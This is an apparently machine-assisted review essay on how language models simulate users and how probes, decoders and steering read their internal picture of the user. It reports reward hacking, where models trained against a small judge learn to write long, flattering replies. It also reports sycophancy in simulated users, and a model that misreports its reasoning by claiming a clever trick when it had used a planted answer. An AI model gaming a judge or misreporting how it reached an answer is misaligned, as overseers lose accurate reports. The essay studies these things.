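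The format is a likely cause. Daniel and Michael Han reported in *Finetune Llama 3* (2024) that the base version of Llama 3 had never learned several special tokens, including those that enclose the speaker's role and the one that ends a message. The developer imone, who published a repaired copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, found that the weights for these tokens were zero (*Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*). If Naous and his colleagues used the Llama template throughout, every message reached this base model wrapped in tokens it had never learned, whereas the chat models had seen them in many examples.

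The chat models also had the advantage of detailed instructions for playing a user, which the researchers chose from several versions because they gave the lowest perplexity on WildChat. Another advantage was that they had been trained on text in which somebody asks an assistant for something. A base model has to infer from the text what kind of document it is. The one-sentence goal helps with that, which may be why it halved the larger base model's perplexity on both collections.

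The best evidence for this explanation is that the base model was a better starting point than the chat model once both had learned the format. The researchers also trained user models from the chat versions of Llama. The 8-billion-parameter one reached a perplexity of 27.25 on PRISM, while UserLM-8b, which was trained from the base model, stayed below 15 with or without a goal. Pangram also rated the chat-based version's text as less human (57% against 80%), although that version was slightly better at sticking to its goal.

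So familiarity with the format probably accounts for much of the chat models' lead, but it isn't clear from the table how much. A fairer test would give the base models the conversation as plain text, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) does when comparing seven base models with their chat versions. In the small Qwen3.5-4B experiment described earlier, the base model's behaviour was also slightly closer to that of real users, with a divergence of 0.557 on one measure, against 0.609 for the chat version.

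The advantage may also depend on how much people differ. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models reproduce the spread of people's answers, found base models generally more accurate on questions where people disagree and chat models more accurate where they agree. A person's next message in a chat is usually closer to the kind of question where people disagree.

### Do better assistants make worse users?

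Naous and his colleagues conclude that larger chat models are worse at playing the user than smaller ones. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user who wanted to know wouldn't have the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In another test, the user asks who sang "I'm a Nut" and the assistant suggests reading about unusual musical instruments instead. GPT-4o kept to its question 71% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%. The researchers suspect sycophancy, since going along with a suggestion pleases the other party. The 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model also has higher perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter version in all four comparisons in the paper's table.

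The evidence does not fully support the general claim. The claim rests on two pairs of models, and in each pair the larger model did better on three of the six measures of behaviour. For example, GPT-4o's opening messages were more varied than GPT-4o-mini's. A safer conclusion is that making an assistant more capable does not by itself make it a better user.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* supports this more modest claim. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained small assistants against different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Replacing a 14-billion-parameter chat model in the user's role with a newer 32-billion-parameter one made almost no difference to the resulting assistant. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help when the simulators were fine-tuned on real users' messages.

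They also tested the assistants with 283 people. The assistant trained against a role-playing chat model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained one, so people noticed no improvement from the training. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. On a benchmark of real requests, its lead over the other trained assistant was largest in creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and coding. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) points out that fine-tuned simulators are harder to adapt to new kinds of user than a model that follows a prompt.

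The most quoted result of *Flipping the Dialogue* should be read with more caution. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, solved 74.6% of 65 mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers see the lower score as a more realistic estimate of how assistants perform with people. But most of the drop comes from mathematics, where the score fell from 85% to 46%, while in programming it fell from 70% to 63%. Every piece of information in the mathematics tasks was necessary, and UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of them, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o, so the assistant sometimes lacked information it needed to solve the problem reliably.

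UserLM-8b also needed restrictions to play the user. The researchers discarded any message longer than 25 words, stopped it from ending conversations, and blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as opening words because it overused them. In 44% of conversations, it added demands that were not in the task. Naous, Laban and colleagues warn in the *microsoft/UserLM-8b model card* that these additions can contradict the user's goal. Real users also leave things out and add demands, but the experiment didn't include real users, so it's unclear whether 57.4% is closer than 74.6% to the result they would produce. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, agents did worse with UserLM-8b than with people.

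### Rewarding the real reply or a judge's approval

UserLM learned by raising the probability of what people actually wrote. Developers could instead train a model on a judge's scores of the replies it writes. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared the two approaches, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The data came from DailyDialog, a collection of two-person conversations about everyday topics such as work and school, so the task was to predict what someone would say to another person rather than to a chatbot.

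In the judge condition, another copy of the same small model scored each generated reply for how closely its meaning matched the real one and how much of the information it included. Each approach had a version that wrote out some reasoning before the reply. This is a problem for likelihood training, because the data contain no reasoning to learn from. Gandhi and colleagues treated the reasoning z as a hidden variable and maximized a lower bound on the probability of the real reply y, given the conversation x:

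log p(y | x) ≥ E_z [ log p(y | x, z) ]

Here E_z is the average over the reasoning the model might produce. Suppose it has two equally likely thoughts about a mother whose child is ill, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The reply's overall probability is 0.25, and the log of that is −1.39. The bound is the average of log 0.4 and log 0.1, which is −1.61. Training can raise the bound by making the reply more probable after either thought, or by making the first thought more common.

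| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Preferred over the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Likelihood | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the models got worse at predicting people. The models learned to write long, accommodating, reassuring replies, and sometimes put several alternative replies in brackets. With reasoning, they scored higher with the judge but did worse on everything else. The gap between the two likelihood versions is small for a test with 100 examples and two annotators, but the judge-trained models clearly failed.

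A 3-billion-parameter judge is easy to fool, and Gandhi and colleagues note that the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Still, the experiment shows that training for approval can damage a model's predictions of people even when the judge is given the real reply. Reward models for chat assistants aren't given that reply and aren't designed to make the assistant sound like a user, so they could damage user prediction at least as much.

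### Reading users and writing them

These results seem to count against the third premise, that what a network infers about people survives in the finished assistant. A chat model with a good picture of its user probably wouldn't answer its own arithmetic problem and then ask the same question again.

To write a user's next message, a model must estimate who the person is and what they want, know how such a person would phrase it, and switch from the assistant's role to the user's. The models in Shekkizhar's test mostly fail to switch roles. GPT-4o with a role-playing prompt often switches roles but gets the style wrong. Neither failure is much evidence of how well a model estimates who the user is and what they want, which is the only one of the three abilities that an assistant needs to answer well.

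If a parent types "hes had 39.5 since yesterday and wont drink", an assistant could infer that the patient is a small child and the writer is frightened, and reply with short, urgent advice. The same model, asked to continue as the parent, might produce a neat paragraph thanking the assistant for its guidance. Fine-tuning with loss masking would encourage this combination, because it trains the model to use the parent's words in forming a reply but not to write them. Shekkizhar and colleagues also distinguish between understanding a user and writing like one, and limit their claims to what a model writes.

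Some evidence suggests that chat models are better at inferring things about users than at writing like them. Zaman and Garimella found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model, inferred people's countries well from their ChatGPT messages. But nobody seems to have tested one model on both tasks with the same users, and a model that fails to write like a user may also have failed to infer much about them. Desai and colleagues found that the two abilities were linked, with Claude Opus 5.5 writing recognizable imitations mainly of the Reddit users it could also identify. But they told the model to imitate the users, so it did not have to take on a user's voice unprompted.

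A model might also infer something about a person and then not use it. Shekkizhar and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Gu and colleagues in which leading models correctly answered over 95% of questions about a character's mental state but correctly predicted the character's behaviour less than half the time. Those models are old now, but if the pattern holds for users, the fourth premise is the weak point in the argument, because what the model infers about the user would have little effect on its replies.

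Good writing is no proof of good reading either. Llama-3-Instruct wrote convincing first messages when there was no user to read.

The failures are evidence against the idea that a chat model routinely works out how the user will react to each reply. If it did, we would expect it to write that reaction more often after the user marker, and Zeng and colleagues would not have needed a separate loss to teach an assistant to predict its user. The failures are much weaker evidence against the idea that a model infers things like age or expertise from what the user has already written.

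A different test could measure how well a model reads users separately from how well it writes as them. A researcher could take a real conversation and collect several candidates for the next message, one from the actual user and the rest from other people who had received similar answers. The researcher would then measure how much the conversation raises the probability the model assigns to each message, compared with the message's probability alone, so that short or common messages gain no advantage. Because people wrote all the candidates, the model couldn't pick out the real one just because it sounded human. If a chat model picked out the real message as often as its base model did, with each given the conversation in a format familiar from its training, fine-tuning would have changed how the model writes users without making it worse at reading them.

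## How a model's picture of its user is measured

A chat model may have inferred a good deal about its user even if it writes unconvincing user messages, so researchers look for that information in its activations and replies. They need a standard for judging a readout, which is the information about the user that a probe or similar tool produces. If a model takes a tourist from Ohio to be French, a readout of "American" matches the tourist's nationality but not the model's inference.

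### Two tests for a readout

Choi and colleagues judge a readout against the model's revealed belief, which is what its replies imply about the user. They add a question about renewing a driving licence to the end of a conversation. If the reply names a renewal centre in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

Because a single reply may be a fluke, the researchers sample several and ask GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which value of the trait each one assumes. GPT-4.1-mini chooses from a list that includes "none of the above". The researchers repeat the question with the list in different orders and average the probabilities across orders and replies. For their synthetic data, they also sample replies from the chat model without giving it any information about the user. The chat model often assumes by default that the user is American, so a reply suited to the United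 States is weak evidence of what it inferred from a conversation if it would have given that reply anyway.

A readout then has to pass tests of consistency and control. Consistency means that the readout matches the revealed belief. Control means that editing the activations to change the readout also changes the model's behaviour. For example, if a model recommends a gown for a formal dinner and researchers edit its activations until the readout switches from female to male, the model should then recommend a suit. Passing both tests does not prove that a readout has found the model's one true representation of a trait, and Choi and colleagues accept that there may not be one.

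### Linear probes on role-played users

In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They generated training data by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given trait, which produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait.

*How High Is 0.6?* describes two kinds of trained probe. Reading probes use the activations after an added prompt that asks the model about the user, and they were right for 94% to 98% of conversations. Control probes use the activations at the end of the user's own message, and they were right for 91% to 96%. The added prompt may cause the network to compute information about the user that it otherwise wouldn't, so the control probes come closer to measuring what happens in an ordinary conversation.

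Chen and colleagues steered the model's replies using the control probes' weights as the direction to add, and built a dashboard that shows people these readings. They measured accuracy against the trait assigned to the role-player rather than the model's revealed belief.

### A decoder trained on revealed beliefs

Each linear probe covers one trait and needs labelled examples of it. Choi and colleagues used a method called LatentQA to train a decoder that can be asked about any trait in ordinary language. The decoder starts as a copy of the chat model, either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers run a conversation through the original model, record the activations and insert them into the copy in place of a row of question marks. They then ask the copy about the original model's picture of the user, such as the user's gender, age or religion.

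The training data, called SynthSys, pairs a system message that indicates a user's trait with a question whose answer depends on that trait. In one pair, the system message states that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. SynthSys covers 80 kinds of trait, six of which the researchers held back for testing. They kept a pair only if the model's revealed belief matched the trait and was stronger than the model's default. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 78,964 of 399,232 pairs remained, so the decoder learned only from the cases, about a fifth of the total, in which the reply clearly reflected the trait.

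For further tests, the researchers used SelfDescribe, a set of 4,000 stereotyped self-descriptions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. In one, the speaker can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew. The researchers also used PRISM, whose participants had real conversations with chatbots and answered a survey about themselves.

Revealed beliefs were hardest to measure in the real conversations. When the researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter model for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation. Asking for a Wikipedia-style summary box or an obituary gave less biased results, so they used those two requests and kept only the conversations in which both answers indicated the same gender. They found no suitable questions for other traits or for the larger model.

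On these conversations, the decoder gave the gender that participants had reported 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chat model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on participants' reported gender did. A probe trained on facts about users can therefore be a poor measure of what the model believes about them. The 73% figure is harder to interpret by itself, because it excludes conversations in which the two requests gave different answers, and because a decoder could score well by always answering "male" if the model took most users to be men.

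With the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder gave the reported gender 47% of the time, no better than guessing at random between male and female. When asked directly, the chat model gave the reported gender 26% of the time if it answered freely and 6% if it chose from a list. The 6% score suggests that the model mostly declined to guess. Choi and colleagues think direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

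To test whether editing activations could control the chat model's replies, the researchers adjusted them in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give a chosen answer, then put them back into the chat model. A decoder that used only layer 15 could read traits about as well as one that used every layer, but when the edits moved its answer from female to male, the chat model's behaviour changed much less. Edits made through the all-layer decoder changed the replies for gender and most other traits tested, although the decoder's answers matched the replies less closely for traits other than gender.

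The single-layer edits probably exploited quirks of the decoder, changing its output without much affecting the information the chat model used. Accurate reading did not guarantee control elsewhere either, as a decoder trained on older, more general data was almost perfect at reading SelfDescribe but much worse at steering.

The researchers also tried edits that did not depend on the decoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace a model's output back to individual neurons, the single units inside a network. The method multiplies each neuron's activity by an estimate of how much a small change in that activity would affect the output. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it finds small groups of neurons that handle intermediate steps, such as identifying the state Dallas is in.

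Choi and colleagues used this method, then a manual search, to pick out 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then pushed a group of neurons towards extreme values while the model processed a user's self-description. The harder they pushed the France neurons, the more likely the model was to enter France as the user's country in a summary box. The decoder's answer shifted roughly in step, although it had not been trained on edits of this kind. The single-layer decoder tracked these changes as well as the all-layer one did, so its earlier failure seems to come from using it to make edits, not from how it reads activations.

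### Reading a user through sixteen concepts

When a decoder answers that a user is a woman, nobody can see what the answer is based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made such answers easier to check by restricting the decoder's input. For each token, an encoder reduces the chat model's activations to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. The decoder receives only those concepts and a question. Since the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to select concepts that are useful for answering many different questions.

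The encoder and decoder learn the concepts together from web text, without anyone defining them in advance. The encoder turns the activations for 16 tokens into concepts, and the decoder uses those concepts to predict the next 16 tokens. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions from SynthSys, holding back gender and age for testing. With 36 million tokens of web text, the decoder identified these two traits about as accurately as a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations. Accuracy was poor when the researchers replaced the encoder with one trained separately.

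The concepts vary in how much they explain. In one example, where the system message identified the user as a woman and she asked about brain fog, the automatically written descriptions of the active concepts mentioned gender and words such as "she" and "girl". For a man asking about hormones, the descriptions mentioned the names Jeff and Luis, and a person checking the answer would have to guess that these meant "male". Huang and colleagues tested how well the method reads users' traits, but they did not edit those traits to see whether the replies changed, so their results support consistency but not control.

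Another of their experiments shows why researchers don't just ask the model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a hard question about prime numbers and included the answer in the user's message as a secret shortcut. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to claim it had used a clever mathematical trick. Decoders that read its activations revealed the shortcut much more often than the model did, although the 16-concept version did so less often than a version without the restriction.

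### What the words alone give away

When a role-played teenager writes about homework and prom, anyone reading the text can tell roughly how old she is. A probe could predict her age correctly because the model represents her as a teenager, or only because the activations preserve the word "prom".

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes comparing every probe score with the text floor, which a simple classifier reaches from the words alone, and with a ceiling, the best accuracy anyone could reach from everything the model received. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

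U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe identifies users' gender correctly 90% of the time in two sets of conversations, each with a ceiling of 95%. In the first set, predictions from word counts are no more than 50% accurate, so the probe recovers 0.40/0.45, or 89%, of the headroom between that baseline and the ceiling. In the second, people keep mentioning husbands, wives and pregnancies, so predictions from word counts are 88% accurate and the probe recovers only 0.02/0.07, or 29%, of the headroom.

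Garg calculated the floor for the conversations that Chen and colleagues had used, with a classifier that counts words and letter sequences.

| Trait | Always the commonest answer | Words of the whole conversation | Words of the user's messages | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
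| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the margin of error of the whole-conversation floor, and every control probe's accuracy is below the floor. The classifier reaches 0.91 to 0.98 accuracy from the user's messages alone, so the clues are in what the role-players wrote as users. Some of those clues reflect the role-player's style rather than the trait. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the trait.

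These accuracies therefore can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat models its users. With a floor of 0.98 for age, a network with a detailed picture of the user would score nearly the same as one that only retained the word "prom". A low score relative to the floor wouldn't settle the question either, because all of the network's information about a particular user comes from the same text. Garg concludes that a proper test needs conversations in which the wording does not reveal the trait.

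Testing a probe on text worded differently from its training examples can leave more room for it to outperform a word-based classifier. Garg gives an example from research on whether models represent truth. Researchers trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probes were right 97% of the time, while a word-based classifier trained on the same number statements was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

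In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) similarly trained probes for users' demographic groups, using templated introductions that either named the user's group or said nothing about it. For several groups, stereotyped content later in the conversation shifted the probes' readings, even when the user had stated a different group. A classifier that had learned only the words of the introductions would probably not react to stereotypes, so this seems to be better evidence of a shared representation than the role-play results.

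The objection also applies less to the SynthSys results. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, and a question about calories does not reveal how often somebody exercises, so the network must have carried that information over from the system message. But the system message more or less stated the trait, so this shows that the network retains facts about a user, not that it infers them from hints. The PRISM result does involve hints, but Choi and colleagues compared their decoder with probes and direct questions, not with word counts, so part of the 61% may come from wording alone.

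### Edits that word counts cannot explain

The objection that word counts can predict a label does not apply to experiments that change a model's activations, because word counts cannot predict what the model will write afterwards. These experiments include the steering by Chen and colleagues, the all-layer and neuron edits by Choi and colleagues, and the belief vectors of Holmov and colleagues, which changed far more answers than random vectors did.

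Steering a model by adding a "female" direction may make it write as it would to a woman, even if it had never inferred the user's gender. This shows that replies can depend on the direction, but not that they normally do. A better test is to remove the information and see whether the behaviour disappears.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured a model's picture of its user by comparing its activations on two versions of a conversation. GPT-4o wrote both versions, on the same topics, for 50 scenarios. In the cued version, each user message hinted at the person's race, gender or age, for instance by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. In the neutral version, filler replaced the hints. Both versions ended with the same request for five film recommendations. The researchers then subtracted the model's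 activations at the end of the neutral conversation from those at the end of the cued one.

When the hints suggested a Black user, the larger this difference was, the more the share of recommended films associated with that group changed, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.85 across five models. Hints that the user was White produced no significant change in any model. The correlation is open to an objection much like Garg's, because conversations worded less like the neutral version might change both the activations and the films more.

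Removing the direction is a stronger test. In the invented two-number layer, removing the part along the direction from France to Japan turns both (3, 1) and (1, 3) into (2, 2), so the rest of the network can no longer use those numbers to distinguish the two users. Yan and colleagues made the equivalent edit while the models wrote their recommendations. The edit could suppress the effect of the hints, often better than an instruction to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. The models largely kept their scores on general benchmarks, so the edit had not worked simply by damaging them.

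This is good evidence that replies depend on what the hints put into the activations, but weaker evidence that the direction represents a person. After a mention of playground games, a model could suggest children's films because it takes the user for a child, or because the conversation has been about childish things. The hints have little in common apart from the group they point to, so averaging over 50 conversations with different hints reduces this problem, but does not remove it. The researchers ran the removal test on only three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. When a conversation contained two kinds of hint, they could remove the effect of one without disturbing the effect of the other only for some models and traits.

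Conversations with two kinds of hint also show that a good readout need not predict the reply. The researchers could largely reconstruct the change in activations from the changes each kind of hint caused alone, but the recommendations moved 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts. *Reading Between the Prompts* also had mixed results with steering. Steering reliably moved the models' representations back to the group a user had stated, but it worked less well in another setting, where answers to direct questions hardly changed in response to either stereotypes or steering.

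A network can hold information about people that barely affects its answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) had Mistral-7B answer survey questions as members of 169 groups of Americans, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. A probe of a single attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, came 21% to 31% closer to the groups' real survey answers than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt shifted the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. These were survey personas, and a real user's traits may affect an assistant's replies more. If they don't, a probe could accurately predict a user's politics from activations that have almost no influence on the replies.

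The result also depends on where in the model researchers look. Robbani measured how closely the distances between groups inside the model matched the differences in those groups' real answers. For groups defined by religion and party, the correlation was 0.44 in the best attention head and 0.17 in the best layer's combined activations, where probes are usually placed. A probe that finds nothing may therefore be in the wrong place. But searching everywhere can produce false positives. With 1,024 heads to choose from, the best one can reach 0.34 to 0.46 by chance, even when the group labels are scrambled. To avoid this, Robbani chose the location using one part of the data and scored it on another.

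## What the picture of the user contains and how it changes

A probe for one trait reveals little about a model's whole picture of its user. To study more of that picture at once, Holmov and colleagues developed Belief Self-Distillation. The method compresses a model's answers about its user into a short list of numbers, which the researchers can read, edit and put back.

### A user in 128 numbers

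The researchers first show the model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it gives each option. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the results. The questions cover 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation, and income. The other eight are trust in AI, tolerance for its errors, interaction style, intent, complexity of reasoning, emotional state, preferred kind of evidence, and whether the user seeks truth, confirmation, or persuasion.

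The method then uses two copies of the model with frozen weights. The first copy reads the conversation, and a matrix A reduces its 4,096 activations at the last token to 128 numbers. The second copy receives only a question about the user. A matrix B expands the 128 numbers and adds the result to the second copy's activations:

v = A h₁

h₂′ = h₂ + B v

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two copies, and v is the user vector. Training adjusts only A and B, so that the second copy's answers b̂ match the answers b that the model gave after reading the conversation. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ b log(b / b̂), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the model gave "university" 80% and "school" 20%. If the second copy answers 50% and 50%, the loss is 0.19. If it answers 75% and 25%, the loss falls to 0.007. The second copy isn't given the conversation,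 so all its information about this user comes through the 128 numbers.

The data consisted of about 27,000 WildChat conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which people or models write to get around safety training. The compression lost little information. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes of the user vector matched the model's own answers 77% of the time, compared with 80% for probes of the full activations.

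The steering test described earlier also covered two other models and ordinary steering on the full activations. The table gives the share of multiple-choice answers about the user that flipped.

| Model | User vector | Full activations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison somewhat favours the user vector, because training fitted A and B to exactly these questions. The researchers also show that edits can change a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but they give these as examples and don't count how often such changes occur.

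The edits were also imprecise. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, answers about the other 12 flipped 37% of the time on average. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since changing the model's representation of the user to "poor" might also change its answer about education. The rest may come from edits that disturb more than they should. The flip rate alone doesn't show how many flips have each cause.

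### The default user

The user vectors for different conversations are very similar. Their average cosine similarity to the mean vector is between 0.89 and 0.92, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Since 0.9 squared is 0.81, roughly four fifths of a typical vector is common to all users and the rest is specific to the person.

Holmov and colleagues interpret the mean vector as the default user. In all three models, the probes classified this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Only the "benign" label had high confidence (0.98). The researchers think WildChat probably shaped this default.

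This portrait may not be literally accurate, for three reasons. Activations in language models tend to share a large common component regardless of the text's topic, so the common four fifths may not consist of assumptions about people. The average over thousands of conversations may also differ from what a model assumes about someone who has typed only "hi". Finally, the questions force a choice, and the one about gender offers male, female and non-binary but not "unclear".

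Other methods produce a different default user. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the default user of Llama-3.1-8B was usually female in stories and often American, rather than a European man. *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalization, tested models on questions whose answers depend on where the user lives, without telling them anything about the user. Most replies from every model assumed the user lived in the United States or another Western country, and the models did not ask. The default user therefore depends on the question as well as the model. For someone seeking advice, the assumptions in the reply matter more than those revealed by a multiple-choice question.

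### Sceptics, troublemakers and shared geometry

The models represented four of the attitude attributes in nearly the same way. The directions from adversarial to benign, sceptical to trusting, low to high tolerance for errors, and hostile to conversational had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Such a model may confuse scepticism with bad intent. If a librarian wrote that she doubted AI answers and wanted sources, the model might infer slightly worse intent. This matters because a model's refusals also depend partly on the intent it infers.

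The choice of data may have contributed to this result. More than half of the texts were adversarial prompts, and the rest were mostly ordinary chats. For any attitude that differs between the two collections, the analysis would find a direction pointing from one collection to the other, even if the model could distinguish the attitudes within ordinary chats. Repeating the analysis on WildChat alone would test this.

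The three models also arranged their users in similar ways, although different organizations had trained the models. Holmov and colleagues measured this with centered kernel alignment, which removes the mean and checks whether conversations close together in one model are also close in another. The scores were between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

They then rotated one model's user vectors to fit another model's, using only conversations on which the two models disagreed. The second model's probe read the first model's belief from the rotated vector in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% after a random rotation. The models seem to represent users in partly compatible ways. However, all three models read the same conversations, and even word counts would probably place similar conversations close together. A comparison with the words alone, like the text floor, would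 show how much of the agreement comes from the models.

### Stated traits and natural conversations

Many earlier experiments told the model about the user or planted strong hints. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such cues produce the same activations as ordinary conversation. They placed a statement about the user before an unrelated task, such as "Hi! I don't have much money" before a request to explain why people must file tax returns. They trained probes on these prompts and tested them on natural conversations, then did the reverse. The table gives the F1 scores, where chance is about 0.34.

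| Model | Trained on stated traits, tested on stated traits | Trained on stated traits, tested on natural chats | Trained on natural chats, tested on stated traits | Trained on natural chats, tested on natural chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The score of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks. Each value of each trait had only four fixed phrasings, and the researchers tested the probe on tasks it hadn't seen but with the same phrasings. The probe could therefore score nearly perfectly by learning to recognize a few sentences, which would be of little use in natural conversations.

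The low scores reflect a change in the standard for a correct answer as well as a change of text. The correct answer for the stated traits was the trait given in the sentence, but for natural conversations it was the model's own multiple-choice answer, which was not very stable. On average, the model gave its most common answer to only 72% to 78% of the differently worded and ordered versions of a question. The probes still captured some information about natural conversations, scoring 0.65 to 0.66 (chance is 0.5) on a measure that ignores where a probe sets its cut-offs between answers.

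The result still limits what the probe scores from *Reading Between the Prompts*, Chen and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues can show about ordinary users, because those studies mostly used stated or acted-out traits. It affects their steering results less. Holmov and colleagues wrote their own statements and did not test the earlier studies' probes, so we don't know how far those probes would fail on natural conversations.

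### When someone else takes the keyboard

A person's circumstances can change during a conversation, and sometimes a different person starts typing. The small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B that steered the model's guesses about age also tested such changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations with five user messages, the first two from one age group and the last three from another. In one conversation, a child asks about dinosaurs, then says that his mother is taking over the computer.

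When the user announced a change of age group, a probe's reading switched almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took up to two turns on average. The probe registered changes to "adolescent" immediately, although that could be because it often predicted "adolescent".

The experiment used only 48 conversations for each condition, and the topic changed along with the speaker. In one conversation, a child's questions about a pirate teddy bear are followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines. GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations used to train the probe, and in conversations of that kind, word counts predict age almost perfectly. The probe may therefore have responded to the topic rather than the speaker, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the model updated its picture of the user.

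Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, put several turns of conversation between the clue to a user's belief and the point where the model was probed. GPT-5-mini played users who believed one of 121 claims (for example, that the Great Wall of China is visible from space), disbelieved it or were unsure about it. After three to six turns on other subjects, the user returned to the claim with a neutral question. A probe of Qwen3-8B at the end of that question identified the user's attitude 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a classifier based on words.

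At the end of the conversation, the network could have this information because it carried a running record of the user's attitude from message to message, or because it used attention to look back at the first message when needed. Attention lets a network use the activations of earlier tokens while processing a new one. To test which explanation was right, Kamdar blocked attention from the last token to the user's first message and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A second probe, for whether the claim was true, stayed above 80% accuracy, so the block had not disrupted the network as a whole.

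This suggests that the model looks up the user's attitude instead of keeping a lasting record of it. The study was small and tested one model at reduced numerical precision, and Kamdar notes that it does not rule out a lasting record in a form that a linear probe would miss. Kamdar also failed to steer the model. The directions separating believers from disbelievers differed greatly from one claim to another, so there was no general "the user believes this" direction to add.

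The user vector of Holmov and colleagues is compatible with either account, because they read the activations only at the end of each conversation, when the network could have gathered the information from earlier messages moments before. If models do rely on looking back at earlier messages, software that deletes old messages to save space could also delete part of the model's picture of the user.

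### The other speaker's feelings

Research on emotions also supports the idea that models look information up. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the current words expressed it. On their test dialogues, the probe chose the correct emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers concluded that if Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a lasting record of someone's emotion, that record is either nonlinear or stored so that attention can retrieve it when needed. When a text mentioned a person again, the model's representation of the emotion associated with that person became active again.

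They also examined how the model separates the user's emotions from the assistant's. They generated dialogues with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker, then compared the activations for each speaker's emotion during both speakers' turns. The current speaker's emotion had nearly the same direction whether the user or the assistant was speaking. The other speaker's emotion had a direction almost at right angles to it. The pattern held when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names.

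While Claude writes a reply, it seems to represent the user's emotion as that of "the other speaker", in a way that would apply to any conversation. These representations also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so a readout of anger in the user could partly reflect the reply the model is preparing.

Readings taken during the user's own message also need careful interpretation. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose. The activations associated with "terrified" rise, although the user has expressed only relief. These activations reflect the danger of the situation, so it would be wrong for a monitor to treat them as the user's mood.

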